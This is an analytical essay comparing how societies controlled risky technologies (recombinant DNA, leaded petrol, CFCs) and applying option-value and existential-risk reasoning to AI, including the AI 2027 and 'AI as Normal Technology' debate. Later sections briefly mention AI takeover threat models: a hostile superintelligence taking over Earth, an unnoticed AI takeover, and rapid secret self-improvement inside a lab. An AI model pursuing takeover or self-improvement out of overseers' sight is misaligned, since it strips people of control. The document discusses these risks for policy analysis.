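Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected someone, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a much easier way to splice genes into bacteria. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy gave the task to Berg.

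The result was Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter published in *Science* on July 26, 1974. Its eleven signatories, who included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until researchers had tried to evaluate the hazards. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they lacked. The other would splice in DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours.

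The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause on gene-splicing experiments the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and says that everyone observed it. Time's *Doomsday* found one precedent, from 1939, when a handful of physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic research that might help Germany. The appeal failed at first because a group in Paris published anyway. The physicists were asking rivals to give up credit for a discovery during an arms race, while Berg was asking people who mostly knew one another, and had little money at stake, to delay a few experiments by a few months.

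In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, along with lawyers and journalists. They agreed to let most work resume, with precautions that rose with the estimated danger. The biologist Sydney Brenner made this easier by championing the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most academic biology in the United States, turned the recommendations into guidelines that set four levels of laboratory security and banned some experiments. A university that broke the rules could lose its grants, but private companies could ignore the rules.

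Researchers then tested the fears behind the rules. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived very poorly in people's intestines. A team at the NIH put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which rarely became infected. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1979 and several more times after that, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. American regulators approved human insulin made by gene-spliced bacteria in 1982.

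One can read the response to gene splicing as a success for caution. Scientists noticed a possible danger before it hurt anyone, stopped the worrying experiments for about seven months, and loosened the rules when further results were reassuring. The Scientist, looking back after 25 years, called the response "remarkably swift". One could also see it as a scare, as Watson soon turned against the rules he had helped bring about, and critics complained that the early discussions had involved too few experts on infectious disease, who could have explained how weak laboratory bacteria are.

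The lack of accidents before 1979 could have come from strict rules or from harmless experiments. Since then, laboratories have done enormous numbers of these experiments under light rules without starting any known epidemic, so the ordinary work was far safer than the signatories feared. The critics are right about the danger, but I think Berg was still right to ask for the pause, because nobody knew in 1974 how safe the work was, and seven months was a short delay for finding out.

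If the danger was tiny, as the first reading holds, forecasters can treat gene splicing as evidence that people can stop and check a technology, but not that they can bring a dangerous one under control. The moratorium also worked only among scientists who published their results. The organisers at Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda, and at about the same time the Soviet Union was setting up a secret weapons programme that later used the new methods to make germs resistant to antibiotics.

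### Lead in petrol

Thomas Midgley developed leaded petrol before he worked on CFCs. In December 1921 he found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped "knock", in which fuel ignites too early and damages the engine. General Motors and Standard Oil formed a company to sell it and called the product "Ethyl", leaving out the word "lead". *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, points out that people had already recognised lead's effects on the nervous system in Roman times.

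In October 1924 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey became confused and then violent. Hospital staff put many of them in straitjackets, and six died. Eleven more workers died around then at plants belonging to General Motors and DuPont. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol, the company selling it suspended sales, and the US Surgeon General held a one-day conference in May 1925. Needleman and Gee record that many experts there warned of harm to the public as well as to workers. A month earlier Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had correctly predicted that the poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

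The industry answered that the deaths came from careless handling inside factories, which it could prevent, and that nobody had shown any harm from the small amounts in exhaust fumes. A Standard Oil executive called the additive a "gift of God". Its defenders also said that nothing else would prevent engine knock, although engineers, including Midgley, knew that ethanol did. Ethanol cost more, and nobody could patent it. A government committee spent seven months examining drivers and garage workers, found no good grounds for a ban, and recommended further publicly funded research. Congress did not fund it, and sales resumed in 1926.

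For the next four decades, most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, a doctor whose laboratory depended on money from the lead industry. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) describes him as the industry's designated spokesman. Kehoe argued that lead occurs naturally in everyone, that the body gets rid of it, and that it does no harm below a certain level. He expected critics to prove otherwise, which was difficult because his laboratory did most of the research. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had needed extremely clean samples to measure the age of the Earth, reported that Americans carried roughly a hundred times as much lead as people would naturally have, which meant that Kehoe had treated the levels in a polluted population as normal.

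Leaded petrol began to decline because it damaged catalytic converters. A 1970 law required American carmakers to cut exhaust pollution sharply, and they chose to do it with converters containing platinum, which lead ruins. Cars with converters therefore needed unleaded petrol. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, the EPA worried that someone would invent a converter that lead did not damage, so it issued rules on health grounds too. The industry challenged the rules in court and lost. Japan had acted even earlier. Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* dates the end of American sales to 1986 and Europe's ban to 2000, though a little leaded petrol remained legal for American cars until 1996. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990.

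Other countries took much longer. Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* (2021) reported that 117 countries were still using leaded petrol less than twenty years earlier. In 2010 Innospec, the last big maker of the lead additive, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep their countries buying it. Algeria sold its last leaded petrol for cars in July 2021, 96 years after the conference in Washington. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

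Leaded petrol did enormous damage. When sales ended in Algeria, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) said that eliminating it would prevent more than 1.2 million early deaths a year and save $2.44 trillion. Dawn's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* traces the dollar figure to a 2010 study that counted better health, lower medical costs and less crime. Both numbers could be well off, because the link between lead and crime is disputed and the death toll comes from a model. But even a tenth of UNEP's toll, sustained for fifty years, would mean six million early deaths. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead from petrol had lowered the IQs of Americans then living by a total of 824 million points, or between two and three points per person.

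Humanity survived leaded petrol easily, and the world's population roughly quadrupled while people were burning it. An optimist can fairly count it as a danger that societies learned to control. A pessimist can reply that this took a lifetime, and that people survived the delay only because lead kills slowly. Few victims knew they had been harmed. A parent wouldn't notice that a child had lost three IQ points, so nobody complains, and the optimists' sequence of injury, lawsuit and reform never starts.

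### What brought control early or late

| | CFCs | Recombinant DNA | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public warning | 1974 | 1973 | 1925 |
| Visible harm | None before the first bans; the Antarctic hole before the treaty | None | Poisoned workers, but nothing obvious among the public |
| Few producers | Yes | Yes, a small number of laboratories | Yes |
| Cheap substitute | At once for spray cans; from the late 1980s for most other uses | Weakened bacteria for the same experiments | Ethanol, which cost more and which nobody could patent |
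| Years from warning to control | 4 to the first bans, 13 to the treaty, 22 to the phase-out in rich countries | 1 to the pause, 3 to federal guidelines | 61 in the United States, 96 worldwide |

A small industry is easy for a government to regulate, but it can also easily organise its own defence. People often say that the ozone treaty was possible because only a few companies made CFCs, and that surely made negotiation easier. But one company controlled nearly all American sales of tetraethyl lead for its first twenty years, and leaded petrol took the longest of the three to control.

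Visible harm does not explain the order either. Gene splicing had injured nobody when scientists paused it, and the first bans on CFCs came seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. In both cases people acted on a theory, which counts against the pessimists' claim that people learn to control a technology only by surviving its failures. Lead had killed seventeen workers before the 1925 conference. The deaths led companies to reform their factories, but once workers stopped dying, the problem appeared to be over, and cars went on emitting lead fumes in the street.

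Substitutes mattered more, though mainly because of who would profit from them. DuPont could sell its replacements for CFCs. General Motors and Standard Oil held patents on lead additives but could not patent ethanol. General Motors had created the market for leaded petrol, but by the 1970s it had sold its share of the lead business and needed unleaded petrol for its catalytic converters, so it helped to end that market.

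It also mattered who did the research and who paid for it. NASA, universities and national surveys studied the ozone layer, and the NIH paid for the tests on spliced bacteria, but the lead industry paid for most of the studies of lead. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision‑making* repeats, in a footnote, the agency's earlier judgement that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more in such histories than a lack of trusted information. The two are hard to separate in the case of lead, because a politician who wanted to act in 1950 would have found twenty-five years of fears and very little independent data. After Patterson and others supplied the data, political will developed in less than a decade, helped considerably by the catalytic converter.

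Three cases are far too few to test so many explanations, and each has features the others lack. But they do rule out a single typical delay that a forecaster could apply to the next technology.

### Which cases people remember

Ozone, gene splicing and lead are selected cases. Writers return to them because each has a clear moral, and they usually choose which one to mention for its moral. HumanProgress, a website devoted to good news about the human condition, features the shrinking of the ozone hole. The European Environment Agency, which favours precaution, published two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2001 and 2013. The first covers fourteen subjects, including asbestos, mad cow disease and the ozone hole. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second, Hansen and Tickner say that most of the cases in the two volumes are warnings that people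 failed to act on.

In the first volume of its histories, the European Environment Agency acknowledged that its contributors held strong views and that most had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman wrote that volume's chapter on ozone. Herbert Needleman, whose studies of children had helped to get lead removed from petrol, co-wrote the chapter on lead in the second volume. Such people know their subjects better than almost anyone, but a book by people whose warnings proved right will contain few false alarms.

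Hansen and Tickner tried to correct for this by looking for false alarms. According to Irish Environment, they investigated 88 cases in which critics claimed that governments had regulated something harmless. They accepted only four as genuine false alarms, including the American vaccination campaign of 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came. This is a useful reply to the claim that regulators constantly respond to imaginary dangers. It does not mean that the other 84 dangers were real, because some were still uncertain and governments had never acted on others.

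The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the treaty's effect, because the weather also changes it. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The next one was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to NOAA (2026), because unusual winds had kept the polar air cold. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) looked for the treaty's effect in the pattern of ozone changes across months and altitudes, and found that it matched the pattern falling chlorine should produce.

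Nobody has a comparable method for the history of technology as a whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists raise 100 alarms, of which 20 are justified, and that governments act on half of the justified alarms and half of the others. Ten justified alarms go unheeded and end in disaster, while governments prevent the other ten disasters. A historian of ignored warnings could study the ten that ended in disaster and conclude that people should always listen. A historian of failed prophecies would have 90 cases to choose from, because the ten prevented disasters did not happen either. To learn how many alarms were justified and how often governments acted on those, a forecaster would need to separate the ten prevented disasters from the 80 false alarms. People who have studied the year-2000 computer problem for a quarter of a century still disagree about whether it was a prevented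 disaster or a false alarm.

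## What makes a risk irreversible, and why it matters

The ozone layer over Antarctica is slowly recovering, but nobody can restore the IQ points people lost to lead or revive the workers it killed. In both cases, people survived to see the damage and changed what they were doing, which would be impossible if a technology killed everyone. People call all of these harms irreversible, but success in dealing with one kind is poor evidence that people could deal with another.

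Every loss is irreversible in a literal sense. Someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis can never have that afternoon back, as Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). He suggests treating irreversibility as a continuum, based on how much it would cost to undo the harm. People can replant a forest, but some repairs cost more than anyone would pay. CFCs are close to that end of the continuum because nobody can collect them from the stratosphere, though they break down over decades if people stop releasing them. Sunstein uses the loss of a wisdom tooth to show that a permanent harm calls for special caution only if it is also serious.

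Other harms cannot be undone at any price, but society can still learn from them. Boiler explosions killed passengers, and the survivors learned enough to make later boilers safer. Similarly, a society that has lost one species can still protect others. Sunstein thinks that people who call the loss of a species irreversible often mean that nothing else could replace it. He adds that an irreplaceable thing need not be infinitely valuable, since parents do not take every possible precaution to protect their children.

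The remaining harms leave people unable to learn from them. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom called a risk "endurable" if its victims could recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it would kill them or permanently cripple them. He considered a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years, horrible but endurable for humanity. An existential risk is terminal for humanity as a whole, and he wrote that such risks offer "no opportunity to learn from errors".

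A disaster can be enormous without being terminal in this sense. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe, and perhaps a tenth of humanity, but civilisation did not collapse. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord discussed this example in *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about his book of the same name. Some forecasting studies count any event that kills at least a tenth of humanity as a catastrophe, so people may already have survived one by that definition.

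### When a loss counts as permanent

In *The precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He gives three forms it could take: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a dystopia from which they never escape. People in such a dystopia might fully understand what had gone wrong but would have no power to act on that knowledge.

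Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, includes a less obvious case, in which humanity survives but never comes close to what technology could achieve. He also quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger, because survivors of the 99% war could have descendants for another billion years. His judgment depends on how much one cares about people who do not exist yet. Someone who counts only those alive today would find the two wars almost equally bad.

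Nobody can be sure in advance that a loss is permanent. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) imagines a worldwide dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown before humanity dies out. A good future is still possible, so on a strict reading humanity has kept its potential. Greaves thinks the takeover should count as an existential catastrophe anyway, because it makes terrible futures so much more likely than good ones. On this view, irreversibility depends partly on how likely recovery seems. If one person puts the chance of overthrow at 1% and another puts it at 40%, they may disagree about whether the same takeover is an existential catastrophe.

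### The value of keeping an option open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why people should be slower to make a choice they cannot reverse. They imagined officials deciding whether to keep a redwood forest for recreation or let loggers clear it, without yet knowing how much the forest would be worth to people. If the officials keep the forest, they can still let loggers clear it next year, but once it is cleared they can't get it back. Keeping the forest therefore has an additional value, which economists call option value, because the officials can decide later with better information.

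In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied a similar choice about a ring road through the public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will choose irreversible projects too often, even if they care only about the average result.

In an example with invented numbers, launching a new technology now yields an immediate benefit of 10. Later, it either yields 10 more, with a probability of 0.9, or causes an irreversible loss of 120, with a probability of 0.1. Its makers can instead give up the immediate 10, wait until they know whether the technology is dangerous, and launch only if it is safe.

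| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 10 + (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 120) | 7 |
| Wait for the truth, then launch only if safe | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Launch now, if people could stop the loss at 20 | 10 + (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 20) | 17 |
| Never launch | 0 | 0 |

Launching is worth 7 and never launching is worth 0, but waiting is better than either, because the makers avoid the loss and keep the later benefit. Ben Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) argues that investors should commit only when delay would cost more than the value of the information they expect to gain from it. Here the delay costs 10, and the information is worth 12, because it gives the makers a 10% chance of avoiding a loss of 120.

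If people could stop the loss at 20, the information would be worth only 2 and launching at once would be best. If the makers learned nothing by waiting, they would face the same gamble later without the immediate 10, for an expected loss of 3. They would then be choosing between launching now and never launching, and they should launch now.

With a loss of 120, waiting to learn the truth is better than launching now if the chance of disaster is above about 8%. If waiting would reveal nothing, launching is better than never launching as long as that chance is below about 15%. Two people who both put the chance at 10% can therefore give opposite advice because they disagree about what anyone would learn from a delay.

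In practice, a delay rarely shows for certain whether a technology is dangerous. Suppose the makers use the time to develop a test that never rejects a safe technology but detects a dangerous one only half the time. Waiting is then worth 3, so they should launch at once. Waiting would be the better choice only if the test caught more than five in six dangerous technologies.

Trying a technology may also be the only way to learn whether it is dangerous. Suppose the makers can first launch at a tenth of the full scale, which yields 1 and reveals the answer. If a dangerous technology did a tenth of the damage in this trial, the plan would be worth 8.8, almost as much as waiting for a perfect answer. Aaron Wildavsky had this kind of trial in mind when he recommended learning from small mistakes. But if even a small trial could cause the full loss of 120, as an escaped virus might, the plan would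 be worth −2, which is worse than doing nothing.

Much of the dispute about AI depends on these possibilities. A pause makes sense as a way to keep options open if researchers can use it to learn how to control systems that nobody has built yet. Someone who thinks researchers can learn this only by building such systems doesn't have that reason for a temporary pause, but does have a reason never to build them if the danger seems great enough. Optimists who expect to learn from released products have to assume that early failures will be small.

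*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, concludes that the economists' result holds more widely than previously recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to give up benefits now for benefits later.

Sunstein rejects the strong precautionary principle but builds a rule on this reasoning. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes that regulators who know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should keep the option of preventing it later, even if this might mean accepting the expense of a safety measure or the delay of a project. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) adds reasons for extra care about the worst cases. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much a small chance of a catastrophic loss matters. Politicians also put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits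 only in the distant future.

People may have an option and still not use it. Sunstein discusses a 1989 ruling by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, about government projects that go ahead without a proper study of their environmental effects. Breyer observed that officials are less willing to abandon a project once they have nearly finished it, so a late study may change nothing. Similarly, any government could have banned leaded petrol at any time after 1925, but the option went unused for decades because refineries, engines and drivers had come to depend on the fuel. A forecaster who assumes that people could stop a loss at 20 also has to consider whether they would do so.

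### When delay is irreversible too

Delay can also do permanent harm. People may die during a pause from a disease that a new technology would have cured, and some inventions that a company abandons may never find another backer. In the example, the 10 that the makers give up by waiting represents losses like these. If that figure were 15, launching at once would be worth 12 and waiting would still be worth 9.

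Sunstein found the same difficulty in climate policy, where he wrote that people often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, so the judge Richard Posner argued that early cuts in emissions would give people the option of stopping warming more cheaply later. But nobody can recover money spent on replacing power stations, and countries that give up coal may build nuclear plants, which bring irreversible dangers of their own. Fisher concluded that nobody could determine from theory alone whether uncertainty was a reason to cut emissions earlier or later. Sunstein thought the likely losses from warming were large enough to justify the expense.

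In the climate debate, "wait and learn" meant continuing to emit greenhouse gases, whereas in the debate about AI it usually means not building something. Option value is a reason to favour whichever course people could more easily abandon later, whether or not that course is inaction.

A rough calculation can compare the deaths during a delay with the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. Suppose, very generously, that a technology would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived. For someone who counts only people alive today, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If the technology prevented only a tenth of the deaths, that threshold would fall to about 0.07 points.

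Counting future generations changes the answer greatly. *Existential risk*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, quotes Bostrom's estimate that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He reasons that the future could be so long and populous that we would lose only a tiny part of it by arriving late, but all of it by going extinct. Few people would accept such a delay for themselves, but the estimate explains why those who care about the distant future often think reducing the risk of extinction easily outweighs the deaths caused by waiting a few years.

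After these deaths, society can still learn, and can lift the ban if it proves to be a mistake. Optimists can reply that a ban might never end, since a government able to enforce it everywhere could be as hard to remove as the tyranny they fear from Bostrom's surveillance system. A ban that held back technology forever would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's own classification, even if everyone lived comfortably. So the case for delay is strongest when people can set a date or a test for ending it and have some reason to believe the authorities will comply.

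### How small risks accumulate

A long delay also exposes people to any other dangers in the meantime, and small yearly risks add up. A 1% yearly chance of ruin, for example, comes to about 63% over a century.

A building with a 1% yearly chance of fire would burn down about once a century on average, and its owner could rebuild it each time. An irreversible disaster also takes away every year that would have followed. Suppose a technology makes a society 5% richer every year but carries a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone in it. After a century, the society's average wealth across all possible outcomes is about 48 times what it was at the start. That high average comes entirely from the 37% of cases in which the society survives and is about 130 times richer, while in the other 63% everyone has died.

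The 63% figure assumes that the risk is 1% every year. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%. The average is still 1%, but the chance of ruin within a century is only about 43%, because in half of the cases there is no risk. Forecasters who are very unsure of the yearly risk should therefore not simply compound their average estimate.

Humanity could avoid ruin indefinitely if the risk kept falling fast enough. With a constant 10% risk each century, humanity would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten centuries and almost no chance of surviving a hundred. If the risk started at 10% and halved every century, humanity would have about an 81% chance of surviving indefinitely. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains Ord's term for this condition, "existential security", as a state in which the risk is low and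 stays low, which requires it to keep falling or be extremely small.

### The time of perils

Ord believes that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period. Because *Homo sapiens* has survived about 2,000 centuries of natural dangers, he infers that they pose an existential risk of less than about 1 in 1,000 per century. He puts the total existential risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, mostly from technologies that people have invented or soon will. If every century were that dangerous, humanity would have about a 16% chance of surviving ten of them. Ord instead expects a few centuries of high risk followed by lasting safety.

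Ord takes the idea from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who described civilisations whose power grows faster than their wisdom. Some learn to restrain themselves and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who is strong enough to get into serious trouble but too impatient to think about the rest of life. In 2020 he wanted better institutions and better collective decisions rather than an attempt to slow technology down. He thought that if some countries held back, others would move ahead of them, and that campaigners would mostly annoy the people they hoped to persuade. In this report's terms, Ord is fairly pessimistic about society this century and optimistic about it afterwards.

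The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this combination needs much more defence than it has received. His *High risk, low reward* examines the common belief that reducing the risk of extinction matters more when the risk is higher. His simplest model gives every century of human existence the same value and the same risk, and assumes that people today can reduce the risk only in their own century.

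Suppose the risk is 20% per century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect a total of five centuries, including this one. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, so the expected gain is 10% of five centuries, or half a century. If the risk is instead 2% per century, humanity can expect fifty centuries if it survives this one, but halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by only one percentage point. The expected gain is 1% of fifty centuries, which is again half a century. Halving the risk therefore adds the same expected time under the pessimist's estimate as under the optimist's, because the pessimist's larger reduction in risk protects a proportionally shorter future.

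Pessimism makes a cut of a given number of percentage points less valuable. In this model, reducing the risk from 20% to 19% is worth a twentieth of a century, while reducing it from 2% to 1% is worth half a century. Even an institution that permanently removed 90% of a 20% risk would add only 45 centuries, far less than the billions of years some philosophers have in mind.

The answer changes if the danger soon passes. Thorstad calculated the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, varying the length of the perilous period and the level of risk after it. The table gives the results in centuries of human existence.

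| Risk per century afterwards | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Trying to survive a period of peril is extremely valuable if the period is short and great safety follows. If it lasts fifty centuries, humanity will almost certainly not get through it, so the later safety hardly matters. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% daily chance of death for a weekend with someone who faces it for a year. The first person should do a great deal to stay alive, but the second has almost no chance of surviving the year and might do better to enjoy the time that remains.

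*Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (Vanderbilt University, 2023) is a misleading headline for Thorstad's argument. He shows that optimism can make reducing the risk more valuable, but in his model optimism does not itself reduce the risk.

Thorstad argues that the usual reasons for expecting humanity to become safer are weak. Sagan and Ord hope for greater wisdom, but say little about why it should grow so much. Thorstad also considers whether nations might unite and so care about everyone's survival. He calculates that even for a country with only 5% of humanity, unity could make survival at most twenty times as important to its government, which is much less than the argument needs. The increase would be smaller for India and China, which each have more than 15% of humanity.

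Drawing on his 2020 economic model, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects richer societies to spend more on safety, because they gain less from additional consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most pessimists blame new technology. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a system for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

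Others hope that people will settle other planets. That would protect humanity from an asteroid, but Ord puts the total risk from natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century. A colony on Mars might offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over Earth.

These objections are strong against anyone who treats the time of perils as obvious, but they matter less to someone who thinks it merely possible. Suppose someone gives a 1 in 10 chance to the most favourable case in the table, in which two dangerous centuries are followed by a risk of 0.01% per century. That possibility alone makes cutting this century's risk by a tenth worth about 16 centuries. A sceptic can answer that 1 in 10 is far too high, because the case requires risk to rise quickly, fall almost to nothing and then stay there.

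Even without a time of perils, reducing existential risk may be well worth the effort. In Thorstad's model, lowering the risk from 20% to 19% is worth a twentieth of a century, or five years of life for the whole of humanity. He accepts that some work on existential risk may be justified by its benefits to people already alive, but he disputes the claim that such work is astronomically more important than, for example, relieving poverty.

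The argument is most awkward for people whose pessimism comes from a low opinion of governments and companies. If they think institutions cannot control this century's dangerous technology, they have reason to expect trouble from the next one too. To believe that everything depends on the present danger, they need to explain why later generations will manage better. Bostrom has suggested that advanced AI might make this possible by putting civilisation under a single authority able to control every other risk. Thorstad leaves that possibility aside, explaining in a footnote that it raises too many questions about AI to settle in one paper.

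## Whether society can respond to AI in time

A short time of perils would give people little time to act. Adaptation to AI would fail if some harm grew beyond people's control before their response took effect. Optimists and pessimists disagree about how long each would take.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people notice a growing harm at 1% of its critical level. It then has to grow a hundredfold to become critical, which takes about 6.6 doublings. If it doubles every six months, people have 3.3 years to respond. If it doubles every month, they have less than seven months. In general, if a harm doubles every *d* months and people notice it at a fraction *f* of its critical level, they have *d* × log₂(1/*f*) months left.

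Noticing the harm earlier helps less when the harm grows quickly. Noticing it at 0.1% instead of 1% would give people about 20 more months to respond at the slower pace, but just over three at the faster one. A response as slow as the one to CFCs, which took thirteen years to produce a treaty, would succeed only if the harm doubled no faster than about once every two years.

Few real harms would grow so steadily. Some level off, as an epidemic does when it runs out of people to infect. Others might appear all at once, like an AI takeover that nobody noticed at 1%. The formula doesn't help in those cases because nobody gets a warning.

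### Collingridge's dilemma

Even with plenty of time, people may not know what to respond to. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early years of the car worried most about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads, a known problem that engineers could fix. Nobody could have predicted the car's later effects on cities confidently enough to justify restricting it.

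Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies that are easy to correct and whose faults appear quickly, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. Optimists can take this as support for trial and error. Pessimists can reply that a company which has rebuilt its work around an AI system will be reluctant to switch it off, and that fast adoption shortens the period in which people know enough to act and can still do so easily.

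### The argument for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish four stages: the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, the decision to use those products, and wider changes in how people work. In an example from Narayanan's slides on the essay, language models are the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Individuals then use the editor to make simple apps, and software closely tailored to each user comes last. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in AI methods does not produce an equally sudden change in society.

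In a 2024 survey, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The figures are dated, but they show how a technology can spread widely before people depend on it. If hospitals and power stations adopt AI slowly, the first mistakes will probably happen in a few places, and the rest can learn from them.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, objects that gradual effects do not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. A change can start slowly and still end somewhere quite different. Another reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, disputes both the slow diffusion and the speed limits. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest for AI that a company uses to do its own research, since that requires neither customers nor a regulator's approval.

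### The argument for rapid self-improvement

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and two others wrote with Scott Alexander, is about that kind of AI. A fictional American company called OpenBrain trains its models mainly to speed up AI research. Each model helps build a better one, which then speeds up the research more. The table shows how much faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms than it would without AI.

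| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Speed of progress in algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Help researchers write code | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Nearly match top experts at running experiments | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Code better than any human, and cheaply | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Do most of the research, leaving most staff with little to add | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Outperform every human at AI research | 50 times |

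In the fictional scenario AI 2027, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, nine months after AI overtakes human coders. The AI company OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself, so the public mostly sees weaker ones. The White House grasps what is happening only in August, when AI has already made algorithmic progress about 25 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

The usual objection to the idea that AI could rapidly speed up its own development is that research also needs computing power, which AI cannot quickly produce. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* answers that better algorithms get more out of the same computers. About half of recent progress came from algorithms, so making them improve ten times as fast would speed up AI progress as a whole about five times. *AI 2027* accepts that research eventually runs into diminishing returns, but expects this to happen only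 after AI has become far more capable than people, so the slowdown would do little to give society time to respond.

The AI 2027 team thought the advances of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower than in their scenario, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Legislators could pass and revise laws in five years, but would barely have time to draft one in ten weeks. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described the scenario as faster than about 80% of the futures the team considered.

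In an early check on the forecast, which a reader quoted on the blog Second Thoughts, the authors estimated that AI was advancing about 65% as fast as they had predicted, but was speeding up software research only 17% as much. The scenario depends mostly on that speedup. The pace has since picked up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about that summer (*We Must Pace the Frontier*).

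### Where the two camps agree

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why it was hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*. In November 2025, they and three of its authors nevertheless published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems able to do virtually everything that top human experts can. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within the next decade.

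Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Lifland mainly about whether a company could build strong AGI largely inside its own laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system would need long experience of the outside world, which would limit how fast it could develop. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Both sides thought that alignment should not be the only defence, that current AI should not run critical systems, and that rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous.

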